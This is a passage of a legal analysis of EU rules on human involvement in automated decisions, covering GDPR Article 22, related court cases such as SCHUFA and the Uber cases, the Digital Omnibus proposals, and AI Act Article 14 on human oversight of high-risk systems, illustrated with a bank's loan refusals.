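The data protection authorities adopted such a test before the GDPR took effect, in the *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017), usually cited as WP251. The Article 29 Working Party, an independent advisory body on data protection, wrote the guidelines and revised them in February 2018. Its successor, the European Data Protection Board, endorsed them that year.

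Under the WP29 guidelines, a controller cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". Its oversight of the decision must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", and the reviewer must consider all the relevant data and have the authority and competence to change the decision. If the reviewer routinely applies automatically generated profiles without any actual influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated. But a decision based on a software recommendation falls outside the ban if a person reviews the recommendation and "takes account of other factors in making the final decision", as quoted in IAPP's *WP29 releases guidelines on profiling under the GDPR*.

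The test easily settles some of the bank's cases. An employee lacks authority if her manager forbids her to override the score, and a trainee lacks competence if he has no idea what the score measures. The case is harder when an employee has both authority and competence but confirms all four hundred refusals she reviews in a day. The reference to actual influence suggests that her review does not count, but an outsider would have trouble distinguishing her from a careful colleague who happened to agree with the software every time.

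The guidelines do not bind courts, and the word "meaningful" does not appear in Article 22(1). A literal reader could object that the authorities have added a condition the legislators left out. National authorities have nevertheless adopted the test. Spain's authority, for instance, requires a competent and authorised person whose action is more than symbolic. Lazcoz and de Hert think the guidelines clearly require meaningful intervention, but they also ask whether the word settles the dispute or only shifts it to another vague term.

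### The Dutch guidance

The Dutch data protection authority published guidance on 23 July 2025, after a public consultation, to clarify what makes human intervention meaningful. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025), the guidance covers the reviewer's knowledge and freedom to consider other factors, the design of the interface, the timing and workload of the review, and governance, which includes training and monitoring how often reviewers override the system. The authority's press release, *Better decision-making with AI* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025), describes the guidance as practical help for organisations and confirms that a decision with meaningful human intervention falls outside Article 22.

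The authority stated its test more compactly two weeks later, in an annex to a letter to the Dutch tax administration. According to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te maken* (2025), human intervention is meaningful if a person's assessment, rather than the computer's, determines the consequences. The employee needs access to all the data relevant to the decision, including anything the person concerned can add, and must be able to consider individual circumstances. She needs enough training to understand, at least in outline, how the tool reaches its results. She must be able to go against the algorithm, and must do so when necessary. If time pressure or a confusing system hinders her, the decision may still count as solely automated.

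A bank can document an employee's authority and competence in a job description, but the last requirement, that she go against the software when necessary, depends on what she does in practice. A regulator would need some evidence of that, and records of clicks alone would not provide it.

*Meaningful Human Intervention*, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' consultation draft of March 2025, illustrates the requirements with workplace examples. An algorithm marks a warehouse employee as an underperformer because he clocked in late, and a reviewer who can look beyond the timesheet notices that he had a dentist's appointment. Software treats an unusually high amount as a sign of fraud, where a person would see a misplaced comma. A manager receives an alert about an underperforming employee and sees at once that the system has linked it to the wrong person. He has the authority to overrule the software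 but cannot do so in practice, because nobody showed him how to correct an entry.

The draft also warns against pressure from the organisation. An insurer's intermediary might instruct reviewers not to decide in the policyholder's favour too often, and a company might punish mistakes so harshly that nobody dares to contradict the system. The draft suggests having reviewers make some decisions before they see the algorithm's output, to keep them alert.

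The draft sets no minimum review time, because the right amount depends on the decision, and it describes itself as a tool rather than a checklist. It also acknowledges that human reviewers have biases of their own and sometimes distrust an algorithm that is more accurate than they are. A bank that answers all the draft's questions conscientiously will probably have a better review process, but no guarantee that a court will accept it.

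### SCHUFA: when the score is the decision

The Court of Justice did not say what "solely" requires in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, although it had the opportunity. Its reasoning still affects lenders whose employees confirm refusals.

OQ, the refused loan applicant, complained to the data protection commissioner of Hesse in October 2018. She wanted SCHUFA to disclose more about the score and to erase data she considered wrong. The commissioner rejected her complaint in June 2020, and she appealed to the Administrative Court in Wiesbaden. That court doubted that SCHUFA could avoid Article 22 merely because somebody else made the final decision, and it referred the question to the Court of Justice of the EU. SCHUFA objected that the case had become pointless because it had already erased the score. The Court of Justice heard the case anyway and examined the three conditions in turn.

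The Court first read "decision" widely enough to cover the score. It then found the "solely" condition met because everyone agreed that SCHUFA's activity was profiling, meaning automated processing that evaluates a person, and the referring court's question described the score as automated. The Court did not ask what the lender's employees had done, because it was examining SCHUFA's calculation, in which no person took part.

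The lender's conduct mattered only for the third condition, the effect on OQ. The Wiesbaden court had asked about a lender that "draws strongly" on the score, and had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was too low. The Court of Justice concluded that the score played a "determining role" and therefore affected her at least significantly. Because all three conditions were met, producing the score was itself an automated decision.

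The Court added its argument about circumvention only after reaching this result. It treated Article 22(1) as a prohibition in principle, which binds a controller even if nobody invokes it. Credit scoring on which lenders rely strongly is therefore now unlawful unless one of the exceptions applies. A German law on scoring might have served as an exception, but the Wiesbaden court pointed out that the law regulated the use of scores, not their production, and seriously doubted that it was compatible with the GDPR.

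### How much reliance is too much

The judgment gives no figure for how much a lender must rely on the score. "Draws strongly", "determining role" and "in almost all cases" describe different degrees of reliance, and the Court did not have to choose between them because the facts satisfied all three. Verfassungsblog (2023) observes that the Court took its account of the lender's reliance from the German court. The case would have been harder to decide if banks had refused 70% of applicants with low scores, or if an employee had also considered income and savings each time.

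Statistics about outcomes may not settle the matter either. Suppose two banks each refuse 98 of every 100 applicants with a low score. Employees at the first bank read every file and find that low-scoring applicants usually have too little income. At the second bank, nobody opens a file, and the only low-scoring applicants accepted are relatives of the manager. WP251 would treat the banks differently because its test is what the reviewer does, whereas a test based on how often the outcome follows the score would treat them alike. The Court did not explain how the two approaches relate.

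The agency also does not control how much its customers rely on its scores. SCHUFA supplies scores to many companies, and one customer may follow them mechanically while another hardly looks at them. The same calculation could then be an automated decision for the first customer but not for the second. To know its own legal position, an agency would have to find out how its customers use its scores.

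A lender that draws strongly on a score but also considers other factors closely resembles one whose decision is predominantly automated. The legislators declined to cover such decisions when they deleted the word "predominantly". A formalist could say that the Court used its reading of "decision" to restore the coverage Parliament had failed to secure when it tried to widen "solely". The better defence of the judgment is that no human took part in calculating the score, so the "solely" condition was met even on its strictest reading. The judgment does not mention Parliament's proposal.

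It is also unclear how far the reasoning applies inside a single organisation. The Court referred expressly to a situation with three parties, and the gap in protection arose because the lender did not know the logic of the score. A bank that writes its own software knows that logic or can find it out, so its lawyer could argue that SCHUFA covers only scores from outside suppliers. The applicant's lawyer would reply that a score calculated by another department can be just as decisive, and that a bank should not gain an advantage by producing it in-house. Hamburg's data protection commissioner read the judgment broadly on the day it came out. According to DataGuidance's *Hamburg*, the commissioner compared credit agencies with AI systems that prepare decisions for other people to make.

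### Uber and Ola in Amsterdam

National courts have dealt more directly with the person who supposedly reviews the output. The fullest example is a set of cases that drivers brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola in the Netherlands, where both have European entities. The Amsterdam District Court decided three of these cases in March 2021 (Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021, *The Ola & Uber judgments*).

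One case concerned drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. They received a message that they had broken the terms of their contract, and lost their income from the app. Uber replied that its software only detected suspicious patterns, which a specialised risk team then investigated, and that two of the team's employees had to agree before Uber closed an account. The District Court accepted this explanation. Relying on the test in WP251, it found enough meaningful human intervention to take the closures outside Article 22.

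That ruling shows that a controller can benefit from describing its procedure well. A procedure with a specialised team and a unanimous decision by two employees looks far more substantial than a single click. But the court was judging the procedure as described, and the drivers had no access to the files that would have shown how the team worked.

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed the finding. It rejected Uber's argument that a human was in the loop and found on the facts that the reviews were only symbolic, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam court of appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). The drivers had lost their accounts without any personal contact, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023* (2023), and Uber had not convinced the court that its employees had a real influence on the outcome. The court also refused to let Uber cite trade secrecy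 to withhold information the drivers needed to understand the decisions.

The two courts applied much the same standard but differed over the evidence. The Court of Appeal expected Uber to provide evidence of what its reviewers contributed, which fits the GDPR's accountability principle that a controller must be able to demonstrate compliance (Article 5(2)). A written procedure requiring the bank's employees to "review" each refusal may therefore not be enough if the bank's only evidence of the review is the confirmation.

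The other two cases, decided the same day, dealt with everyday management by software. Uber's drivers asked about the system that matches them with passengers, the one that sets prices in advance, and their average ratings. Ola's drivers asked about a "fraud probability score", an "earning profile" and the allocation of rides. The dispute was largely about the third condition, since losing a single ride costs a driver little, although many small automated choices can together determine what a driver earns. WageIndicator lists the significance of the effects among the legal questions in the Ola case. Metikoš (2023) notes in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* that the court granted most of the drivers' requests for information about the algorithms.

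The Dutch fine against Uber in August 2026 also concerned automated dismissals.

### When a person was enough, for a time

An Austrian case produced another finding that human involvement was sufficient. Austria's public employment service planned to use an algorithm that estimated jobseekers' chances of finding work and sorted them into groups with high, medium and low prospects, which could influence the support they received. Counsellors would see the result, discuss it with the jobseeker and make the final assignment. The data protection authority prohibited the system in 2020, partly because it expected counsellors under time pressure to adopt the results unchanged.

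The Federal Administrative Court lifted the prohibition in December 2020. It considered the counsellors' final say sufficient, and gave weight to the instructions and training meant to stop them from adopting the results uncritically. In its view, the mere possibility that some counsellors would do so anyway did not make the whole system automated decision-making.

The court took a middle position. It required more than a human's presence, but it judged the arrangement by its design and did not demand proof of how each counsellor behaved. An employment service could plan to meet this standard. Its weakness is that training may not change what counsellors do under time pressure.

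Austria's Supreme Administrative Court set the ruling aside in December 2023, two weeks after SCHUFA. It held that the calculation could itself be an automated decision if it largely determined how counsellors assigned people, and sent the case back to have that examined. The same public body had commissioned the algorithm and employed the counsellors, so the court evidently did not limit SCHUFA to scores that one company passes to another.

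A Portuguese university used software to monitor students during exams and left the final decision about suspected cheating to its teaching staff, without clear instructions. Portugal's data protection authority did not consider the staff's role necessarily enough to take the decision outside the ban. The Future of Privacy Forum concludes from this and similar cases that people with the power and competence to decide also need clear instructions or training on when to follow the system's recommendations. Without them, lecturers have little reason to question a high suspicion score.

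Courts in Amsterdam and Vienna each found the human involvement sufficient based on how an organisation had designed its review, and higher courts overturned both findings. Two cases are too few to prove a general rule, but they suggest that a formal right to overrule the software is an unreliable defence, particularly since SCHUFA gave courts a way to look past the final decision-maker.

### Decisions made in stages

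All of these disputes presuppose that somebody at least saw the case, but software often decides which cases a person sees. Reuben Binns, a computer scientist, and Michael Veale, a legal scholar, examined this problem in *Is that your final decision?* (2021), a paper on processes that combine automated and manual stages.

Suppose an employer receives 1,000 job applications. Software rejects 900, and recruiters spend fifteen minutes on each of the remaining 100 before choosing whom to hire. Nobody looks at the 900. Binns and Veale describe this kind of selective automation, in which a process has adequate human input in general but none for a particular group. The recruiters' work may take the process outside Article 22 if it is assessed as a whole, but from the position of an applicant whom the software rejected, the decision was solely automated. The second approach fits the wording better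 because the article gives the right to an individual "data subject", and recital 71 mentions "e-recruiting practices without any human intervention" as an example of a solely automated decision.

The position is less clear when software leaves the choice to a person but first removes some of the options. A recruiter given a list of five candidates may choose freely among them but has no discretion over a sixth whom the software left out. A bank's system might let an employee choose only between refusing a loan and granting it at 9% interest, when a person assessing the same file from the beginning would have offered 5%. The employee could satisfy every part of the WP251 test within that choice. The Dutch draft recognises the problem where an interface offers only yes or no, but the guidelines focus on changing "the decision" and give little help in identifying what it is.

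Binns and Veale also ask when an effect has to occur. An insurer's software might pay most claims at once and send suspicious ones to an investigator. No claimant loses money until a person has looked at the claim, but the software has already sorted everyone, and those it flagged may wait weeks for a payment that others received immediately. Whether the sorting is a significant decision depends on whether one considers its potential effects or only its actual effect on each claimant. Binns and Veale doubt that courts or regulators could find interpretations that are clear, fair and consistent across realistic systems.

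The Court of Justice has since answered part of the question in SCHUFA, holding that an early automated step can be the decision if a later decision-maker draws strongly on it. That clearly covers the 900 rejected applicants and probably the sixth candidate too, because the list determined what happened to them. The ruling helps the insurance claimant less. If investigators reject half of the claims they receive, the software has influenced who is investigated but has not determined the result.

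### The Dutch tax administration

The Dutch tax administration uses this last kind of sorting on a large scale. Its software selects tax returns for extra attention, and an official may then check them by hand. In October 2024 the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) advised the government on when Article 22 permits this. The government summarised the advice in an answer published by the Tweede Kamer (2025), the lower house of parliament. According to that summary, agencies may make such selections without a specific law if the selection is only used to assess whether to make enquiries and any consequences follow after meaningful human intervention. Further conditions apply, including a prior examination of the risk of discrimination.

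In its letter of August 2025, the authority also considered the effects of the selection itself. It accepted that some extra effort, or a light routine check, does not normally affect a taxpayer significantly. That changes if the administration stores the label and uses it again, or passes it to other public bodies. Repeated selection can also affect a taxpayer significantly. For example, chronically ill people with low incomes may claim high deductions for medical costs every year, and a rule that selects such returns would single them out each time. An official reading one file might not notice this pattern, and even excellent human review of each return could leave its effect unchanged, so the authority requires the administration to examine it separately.

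According to the letter, the administration was using more than 100 selection tools, the oldest dating from 1994 or 1995. It reported human intervention for over three quarters of them and none for almost 15%, and it did not know about the small remainder. The authority told the administration to investigate whether the intervention was also meaningful, whereas a formalist would have counted the tools with human intervention as compliant. The authority did not condemn the tools without human intervention outright, because some of them might not lead to any significant decision.

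Few records were available to settle the question. The GDPR requires an impact assessment before high-risk processing, and Lazcoz and de Hert see it as the best place for a controller to show that its human reviewers make a difference. The administration had carried out an assessment for fewer than 10% of the tools. For more than half of the tools, the selection criteria were based on general experience or had no documented basis.

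The authority asked for a plan by 1 December 2025 and received it on time. In February 2026 it judged that the plan offered a solid basis for improvement but that everything depended on how the administration carried it out (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Beoordeling Plan van Aanpak*, 2026). The administration intends to finish testing the tools with the greatest potential risks by 31 December 2026 and to correct any defects afterwards. The authority has warned that delay could lead to heavier enforcement measures.

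## GDPR: what a person must do when a decision is contested

If the bank removes the employee's click and lets its software refuse applicants alone, Article 22 clearly applies. The bank then needs one of the three grounds that Article 22(2) allows for solely automated decisions: a contract, a law or the applicant's explicit consent. Whichever ground it relies on, it must also give the applicant a way to have a person look at the refusal.

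### The three grounds

Consent is an awkward ground for a lender because it is valid only if the applicant gives it freely, and she can withdraw it at any time. If the bank turns away everyone who declines automated assessment, she has little choice. If it offers a human assessment instead, her consent is more credible, but the bank has to keep analysts for applicants who refuse.

An EU or national law can also authorise the decision, for example to monitor fraud and tax evasion (Recital 71). Such a law must contain suitable safeguards, because the minimum list in Article 22(3) covers only decisions based on contract or consent. In SCHUFA, however, the Court of Justice treated that list as the minimum for these laws too. Under Article 22(4), the bank could use sensitive data, such as health records, only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest.

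Most lenders would rather rely on the contract ground, which applies if the decision "is necessary for entering into, or performance of, a contract". This wording is ambiguous. Read literally, it always covers lending decisions, because a bank cannot lend without deciding whether to lend. But the decision in question is one based solely on automated processing, so the wording can also be read to require that the automation itself be necessary. A bank whose analysts could make the decision will struggle to show that it is.

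The data protection authorities took the stricter view in their 2017 guidelines, under which automation is not necessary if an effective and less intrusive method exists. They suggest it might be necessary when an employer receives tens of thousands of applications for a job, since there may be no practical way to draw up a shortlist without software. The literal view would allow almost any automated decision about a customer, which leaves very little of the ban. The Digital Omnibus would change the law most on this question of necessity.

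### Two meanings of "intervention"

Suppose the bank has a valid ground for automating the decision and refuses the applicant. She replies that the mortgage default in her file belongs to someone with the same name who is eleven years older, and that she started a better-paid job on Monday. Article 22(3) entitles her to human intervention, to express her point of view and to contest the decision, but it does not define any of these rights.

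On a formalistic reading, an employee can meet the GDPR's requirements by opening the applicant's file and running the score again. The software uses the same record, so the result is the same, and the employee tells the applicant that a member of staff has looked at her case and the refusal stands. A person has intervened, and the applicant has expressed her view and contested the decision, but nobody has considered whether she was right.

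On a purposive reading, the employee must address what the applicant wrote. He compares the dates of birth, sees that the default is not hers and has it removed. He asks for her new employment contract and assesses the loan again, with the power to grant it. She has a right to a real reassessment but not to a loan, so he may still refuse, for example if her new salary does not cover the instalments either.

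The formalist can point out that Article 22(3) lists the three rights side by side and sets no standard for "intervention". The Platform Work Directive requires trained reviewers and substantiated replies, which shows that legislators can set more detailed requirements when they want to. But a right to contest a decision makes little sense if the person who receives the objection cannot change anything. Under the 2017 guidelines, this reviewer must therefore meet much the same test as one who acts before the decision, and must also consider anything the applicant adds.

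The formalistic reading seems weaker here than on the question of whether a decision is automated. On that question, the word "solely" supports it. Nothing in Article 22(3) gives it similar support, and the provision's purpose is harder to dispute because it is worded as a safeguard.

For consumer loans, Article 18 of the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive sets more detailed rules. A consumer can demand human intervention whenever the assessment of her creditworthiness "involves" automated processing, so a click by an employee does not remove the right. The intervention consists of a clear explanation of the assessment, a chance for the consumer to express her view, and a review of both the assessment and the loan decision. Member states were due to apply these rules from 20 November 2026. A purposive reader will treat them as evidence of what EU legislators mean by intervention, while a formalist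 will answer that they were needed only because the GDPR does not go that far. Under either reading, the bank in the example can no longer meet its obligations just by re-running the score, at least for an ordinary consumer loan.

Even on a purposive reading, the GDPR does not require an independent reviewer, so the manager who set the cut-off score could hear complaints about it. Article 12 requires the bank to respond within a month, which it can extend by two more for complex requests. If the bank declines to act, it must give its reasons and tell the applicant that she can go to the data protection authority or a court.

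### Why review depends on explanation

The applicant could point to the namesake because she somehow knew about the default. If the bank had told her only that her score was too low, she would have had no argument to make.

The Court of Justice dealt with this problem in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a woman, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found that she was not creditworthy enough. She asked Dun & Bradstreet how it had reached that result, and the Austrian data protection authority ordered it to tell her. The company appealed and invoked its trade secrets.

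In 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court held that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by explaining too little to CK, who had been refused a €10 phone contract. CK sought to enforce the ruling, but the city authority in Vienna refused because, in its view, the company had already told her enough. The Viennese court that took up her case said the company's disclosures suggested that her credit was very good, which did little to explain the refusal. It asked the Court of Justice what the company had to disclose to her.

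The answer depended on Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, which gives people access to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. The Court compared the language versions and found that they stress different things. The French "utiles", for instance, means "useful", while the German and English words are closer to "understandable". The Court then held that the main purpose of the information is to let people use their rights under Article 22(3) effectively. Someone who does not understand the reasons for a decision cannot sensibly express a view on it or contest it.

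The company therefore had to explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to CK's data to produce her credit profile. She had to be able to understand which of her data it had used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step in the calculation would be concise and intelligible enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have led to a different result.

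In an explanation of that kind, the bank might tell the applicant that she would have got the loan without the mortgage default, and she would see the mistake at once. But it could also tell her, truthfully, that €400 more income a month would have been enough, and she would leave thinking she earned too little. A refusal usually has several such explanations, and a lender can choose a convenient one. This is a reason to insist on the other half of the Court's requirement, that she learn which data went into the score.

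The Court did not require Dun & Bradstreet to publish its algorithm, but the company could not decide for itself what to withhold as a trade secret. A company that considers the information protected must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests in that particular case and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had excluded access as a rule whenever it would endanger a business secret, and the Court held that national law cannot settle the balance in advance.

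The judgment makes the formalistic reading of human intervention harder to maintain, although it does not define the term. Helping CK to prepare an objection would serve little purpose if an employee could answer it by running the same automated process again. By the same reasoning, the reviewer needs to understand the decision at least as well as the person contesting it.

This is a particular problem when another company produces the score. After SCHUFA, a credit agency can be responsible for an automated decision, so CK could ask Dun & Bradstreet to have a person review her profile. But the GDPR does not give her a single reviewer who can both correct the profile and accept her as a customer. The agency's reviewer could correct it but could not make the phone company accept her, and the phone company's employee could accept her but might not be able to explain the profile.

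### What checking by hand means at the airport

The Court gave its most detailed account of human review in a case about airline passenger data, *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19), decided on 21 June 2022. A Belgian human rights organisation had challenged the Belgian law implementing the EU's Passenger Name Record Directive of 2016. Under the directive, airlines send passenger data to a national unit, whose software checks the data against databases and preset criteria to find people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. Article 6(5) requires the unit to review every match individually "by non-automated means" before anyone acts on it.

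The Court had figures showing that, in 2018 and 2019, human reviewers had found that at least five out of every six people the software identified were false matches. It accepted the scheme only on a strict interpretation, and it made the scheme's suitability depend on this review working properly.

Member states therefore have to give the reviewing officials clear and precise rules. The officials need objective criteria for checking whether the match really concerns someone who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime, and whether the automated processing is free of discrimination. If the review yields no reasonable suspicion, or gives reason to think the software discriminates, the unit must not pass the match on. It has to document the review so that others can check its lawfulness afterwards. If the automated and human results differ, the police and other authorities must, where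 appropriate, prefer the human result.

The Court also ruled out self-learning systems that change their own assessment criteria without human involvement. It worried that officials might be unable to find out why such a system had produced a match, which would make their review pointless and prevent the passenger from challenging the result effectively in court.

A bank's lawyer would have good grounds to argue that this reasoning does not carry over directly to Article 22. The passenger directive expressly requires an individual review of every match, whereas Article 22(3) gives a review only to those who ask. The passenger scheme is mass surveillance by the state, and the Court was interpreting it so that it would not conflict with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. A refused overdraft is less serious, and the bank is a private company free to choose its customers. The Court excluded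 self-learning systems partly because the directive refers to "pre-determined" criteria. The GDPR contains no such phrase, and nobody has seriously suggested that it bans machine learning in credit scoring.

The Court's reasoning about what counts as a review carries over to the GDPR. The Court held that an official's presence was not enough. He had to have something to check the match against, be able to understand it and leave a record, and his conclusion had to be able to override the software's. None of these requirements depends on the context of terrorism or air travel. The requirement of understanding reappears in *Dun & Bradstreet*, under the GDPR and against a private company, and the duty to keep records closely resembles the GDPR's accountability principle. The case for applying the full standard is strongest where a public authority uses software to make decisions under national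 law, as a tax office might, because the Charter then binds the decision-maker directly. For the bank, the standard is better used as an argument by analogy.

### The Digital Omnibus

While the courts were working out these safeguards, the Commission proposed to rewrite Article 22, which contains them. Its Digital Omnibus of 19 November 2025 would make two changes, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. The article would set out when automated decisions are permitted, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. An automated decision could also count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have taken it.

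EDRi objects to both changes. In its view, the first replaces a prohibition with limited exceptions with a permission subject to conditions, which weakens the article as a structural safeguard. It also believes the second greatly extends companies' discretion. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, similarly describes the proposal as a move away from a general ban.

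The first change matters less than it may appear, because "forbidden except in cases A, B and C" and "allowed only in cases A, B and C" permit exactly the same decisions. The wording could still affect doubtful cases, since a court will normally read exceptions to a prohibition narrowly and has less reason to do so with a list of conditions. The second change settles the argument about the word "necessary" in favour of the literal reading, so the bank could automate its refusals even with its ten analysts available.

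The industry groups that wanted more certainty about Article 22 had reason to be pleased. In Joint Opinion 2/2026 of February 2026, the EU's data protection authorities broadly supported simplification but raised serious concerns about parts of the package, especially the proposed new definition of personal data.

The Council then restored the first half of Article 22 and kept the second. Its presidency explained the compromise in a note of 17 April, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (Council of the EU, 2026). At the request of several governments, and after looking again at the Joint Opinion, the presidency drafted a text that preserves "the structure of the prohibition with limited exemptions". But recital 38 would clarify that a decision can be necessary for a contract even if automation is not the only way to take it.

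Recital 38 of the next draft, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) of 21 May, opens with the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision. It then states that a company is not prevented from automating a decision just because a human could make it. If several equally effective automated solutions exist, the company should choose the least intrusive. This last condition resembles the old necessity test but is much milder, because it compares automated solutions only with each other, not with a human analyst.

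Critics of the GDPR were not satisfied. Svenskt Näringsliv's *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* ("The Council backs away from simplifying GDPR rules"), from the Swedish business federation, calls the Council's change of course a step in entirely the wrong direction. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) complains that the Council "trims the statute, fattens the recitals" and so leaves more to regulators whose strict readings caused the trouble. The complaint has some force for Article 22, because a recital helps a court interpret an article but is not binding on its own. If the clarification about contracts stays only in recital 38, a refused applicant could still argue that "necessary" in the article means what the 2017 guidelines took it to mean. She would probably lose, because the recital plainly contradicts her, but the bank could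 not be certain of winning.

The member states adopted their negotiating mandate on 21 October 2026, and the Council published it as document ST 14756/2026. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). Public debate since then has mostly concerned other parts of the mandate, such as cookies and the use of personal data to train AI. In *AI*, noyb, the Austrian privacy organisation chaired by Max Schrems, attacks the training provision as "digital expropriation". The May wording of recital 38 was a stage in the Council's negotiations, and talks with Parliament may change it again.

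Parliament has not yet settled its position, and Rudl expects it to do so in February 2027. The joint draft report by its civil liberties and industry committees, from June 2026, largely keeps the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier civil liberties draft, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). *EU lawmakers' first draft sets stage for changes to Digital Omnibus package* (Tar, 2026) reported that the rapporteurs presented it in July, ahead of negotiations on amendments after the summer. noyb's *Ranking*, published in October, graded more than 1,000 of the amendments that members then tabled. It found that the largest group, the centre-right European People's Party, was the keenest to reduce privacy protections, while the Social Democrats, the Greens and the Left mostly wanted to strengthen them. noyb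 is a campaign group and has its own view of what counts as protection, but the split suggests that the committees' draft may change.

The Commission denies that it is lowering standards. Its justice commissioner, Michael McGrath, said in November 2026 that simplification "does not mean deregulation", according to Duball's *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates*.

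### More weight on the review afterwards

If either the Commission's wording or the Council's recital becomes law, the bank will have less reason to employ someone to click "confirm". It can rely on the contract, admit that its software decides, and offer a review to anyone who asks. The applicant benefits in one respect, because she keeps safeguards she might have lost if an employee had confirmed the decision.

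When a bank reviews refusals only on request, a wrongly refused applicant loses the chance that somebody will notice the mistake before the refusal goes out. How much this matters depends on how good the reviewers are and how many people complain. Suppose the bank refuses 30,000 applicants a year, 1,500 of them wrongly. If employees spend ten minutes checking each refusal beforehand and catch 30% of the errors, they correct 450 refusals in 5,000 hours. Now suppose the bank reviews only on request, and 1,000 people ask, including 150 of the wrongly refused. Employees spend 45 minutes on each request and correct 60% of the errors in the cases they review, because the applicants have told them what to look for. They correct 90 refusals in 750 hours. Each correction takes less work, but 1,410 people remain wrongly refused instead of 1,050.

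These numbers are invented, and the result could easily be reversed at a bank with inattentive initial reviewers and a well-known complaints desk. More applicants might ask for a review if the refusal letter named the data that counted against them and explained how to reach a person. The bank could also use successful complaints to find others with the same problem, since a single confused record may point to a fault in how the software matches names.

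Recital 38 in the May draft does not set out what the reviewer must do. Moving most of the protection from Article 22(1) to Article 22(3) would therefore make that protection depend on the undefined word "intervention", so EDRi's fear that the intervention will become a formality is reasonable. *Dun & Bradstreet* and the Consumer Credit Directive make this less likely for loans than for, say, job applications.

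The Omnibus would also affect how people find out what to contest. AK Europa warns that narrower duties to inform people would make their other rights harder to use. Turki (2026), in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, reports on a European Trade Union Institute study that finds the proposal weakens the data protection rights of all workers in the EU. Uber drivers, for example, have used data requests to defend their rights.

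The Commission wanted companies to be able to refuse access requests made for purposes other than data protection. Under the Council's narrower May draft, the company would have to demonstrate an abusive intention. But the draft's examples of abuse include requests made with the intention "to adversely affect a judicial procedure". An applicant who requests her data to sue a bank for refusing her a loan should be safe, since preparing a case is different from disrupting one. But the bank's lawyer may well disagree, and the applicant would have to win that dispute before she could challenge the loan refusal.

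## AI Act: human oversight of high-risk systems

A bank can try to take its loan refusals outside Article 22 of the GDPR by having an employee confirm them, but this does not take its software outside the AI Act's high-risk category. Annex III lists assessing the creditworthiness of individuals as a high-risk use. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a person's involvement cannot change a system's purpose, so it does not affect whether the system falls under Annex III. Human oversight is one of the duties that apply to high-risk systems. The formalistic and purposive readings of the AI Act therefore differ mainly over what the bank and its software supplier have to do.

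### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

Paragraph 1 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that they "can be effectively overseen by natural persons" while in use. On a formalistic reading, the words "can be" mean that the duty concerns the product's design, so a provider can meet it even if the buyer's staff never look at the screen. A purposive reader will stress "effectively" and argue that a design fails if ordinary employees cannot use it to catch a mistake.

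Under Article 14(2), human oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights from normal use and foreseeable misuse, especially risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. The Act therefore states its purpose explicitly, whereas a purposive reader of Article 22 GDPR has to infer the purpose from the structure of the law. An employee whose only job is to console refused applicants would not serve that purpose.

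It can still be hard to tell whether an overseer has reduced a risk to fundamental rights. The legal scholars Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, borrow an example from hiring. A provider tells its customers that the software should select every group at no less than 80% of the rate of the most successful group. The software then shortlists four of ten men and three of ten women, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's. The result is unfair by the provider's standard, but one more woman on the shortlist would have removed the difference, so the overseer may reasonably judge the process fair. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that she should apply EU non-discrimination law, which has relied more on context than on statistics, rather than the provider's figure.

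Under paragraph 3, oversight measures must be commensurate with the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. The provider can build them into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, it could build a screen that shows the data behind a score and recommend that the bank give each analyst no more than forty files a day. Because the measures must be commensurate with risk, the bank can argue for lighter oversight of €300 overdrafts than of mortgages.

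Paragraph 4 lists five abilities that the provider must give overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate". The bank examples in the table are invented.

| Ability | Real use at the bank | Nominal version |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | An analyst knows that scores are unreliable for people who have just moved to the country | The manual has a chapter on limitations that nobody opens |
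| Remain aware of automation bias | She forms a view of the file before she looks at the score | She closes the same pop-up warning every morning |
| Interpret the output correctly | She knows that a score of 62 is not a 62% chance of repayment | The screen links to a glossary |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | She grants the loan despite the score | She has an override button and a manager who complains when she uses it |
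| Intervene in the system or stop it safely | She halts scoring after a faulty update | The stop button works, but nobody on duty at weekends may press it |

A formalist can fairly point out that the article does not require overseers to use these abilities a certain number of times or with a certain degree of success. A purposive reader can reply that paragraph 4 exists "for the purpose of implementing" the earlier paragraphs, including the requirement of effective oversight, so the five abilities are not a complete checklist.

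### Two people for a biometric match

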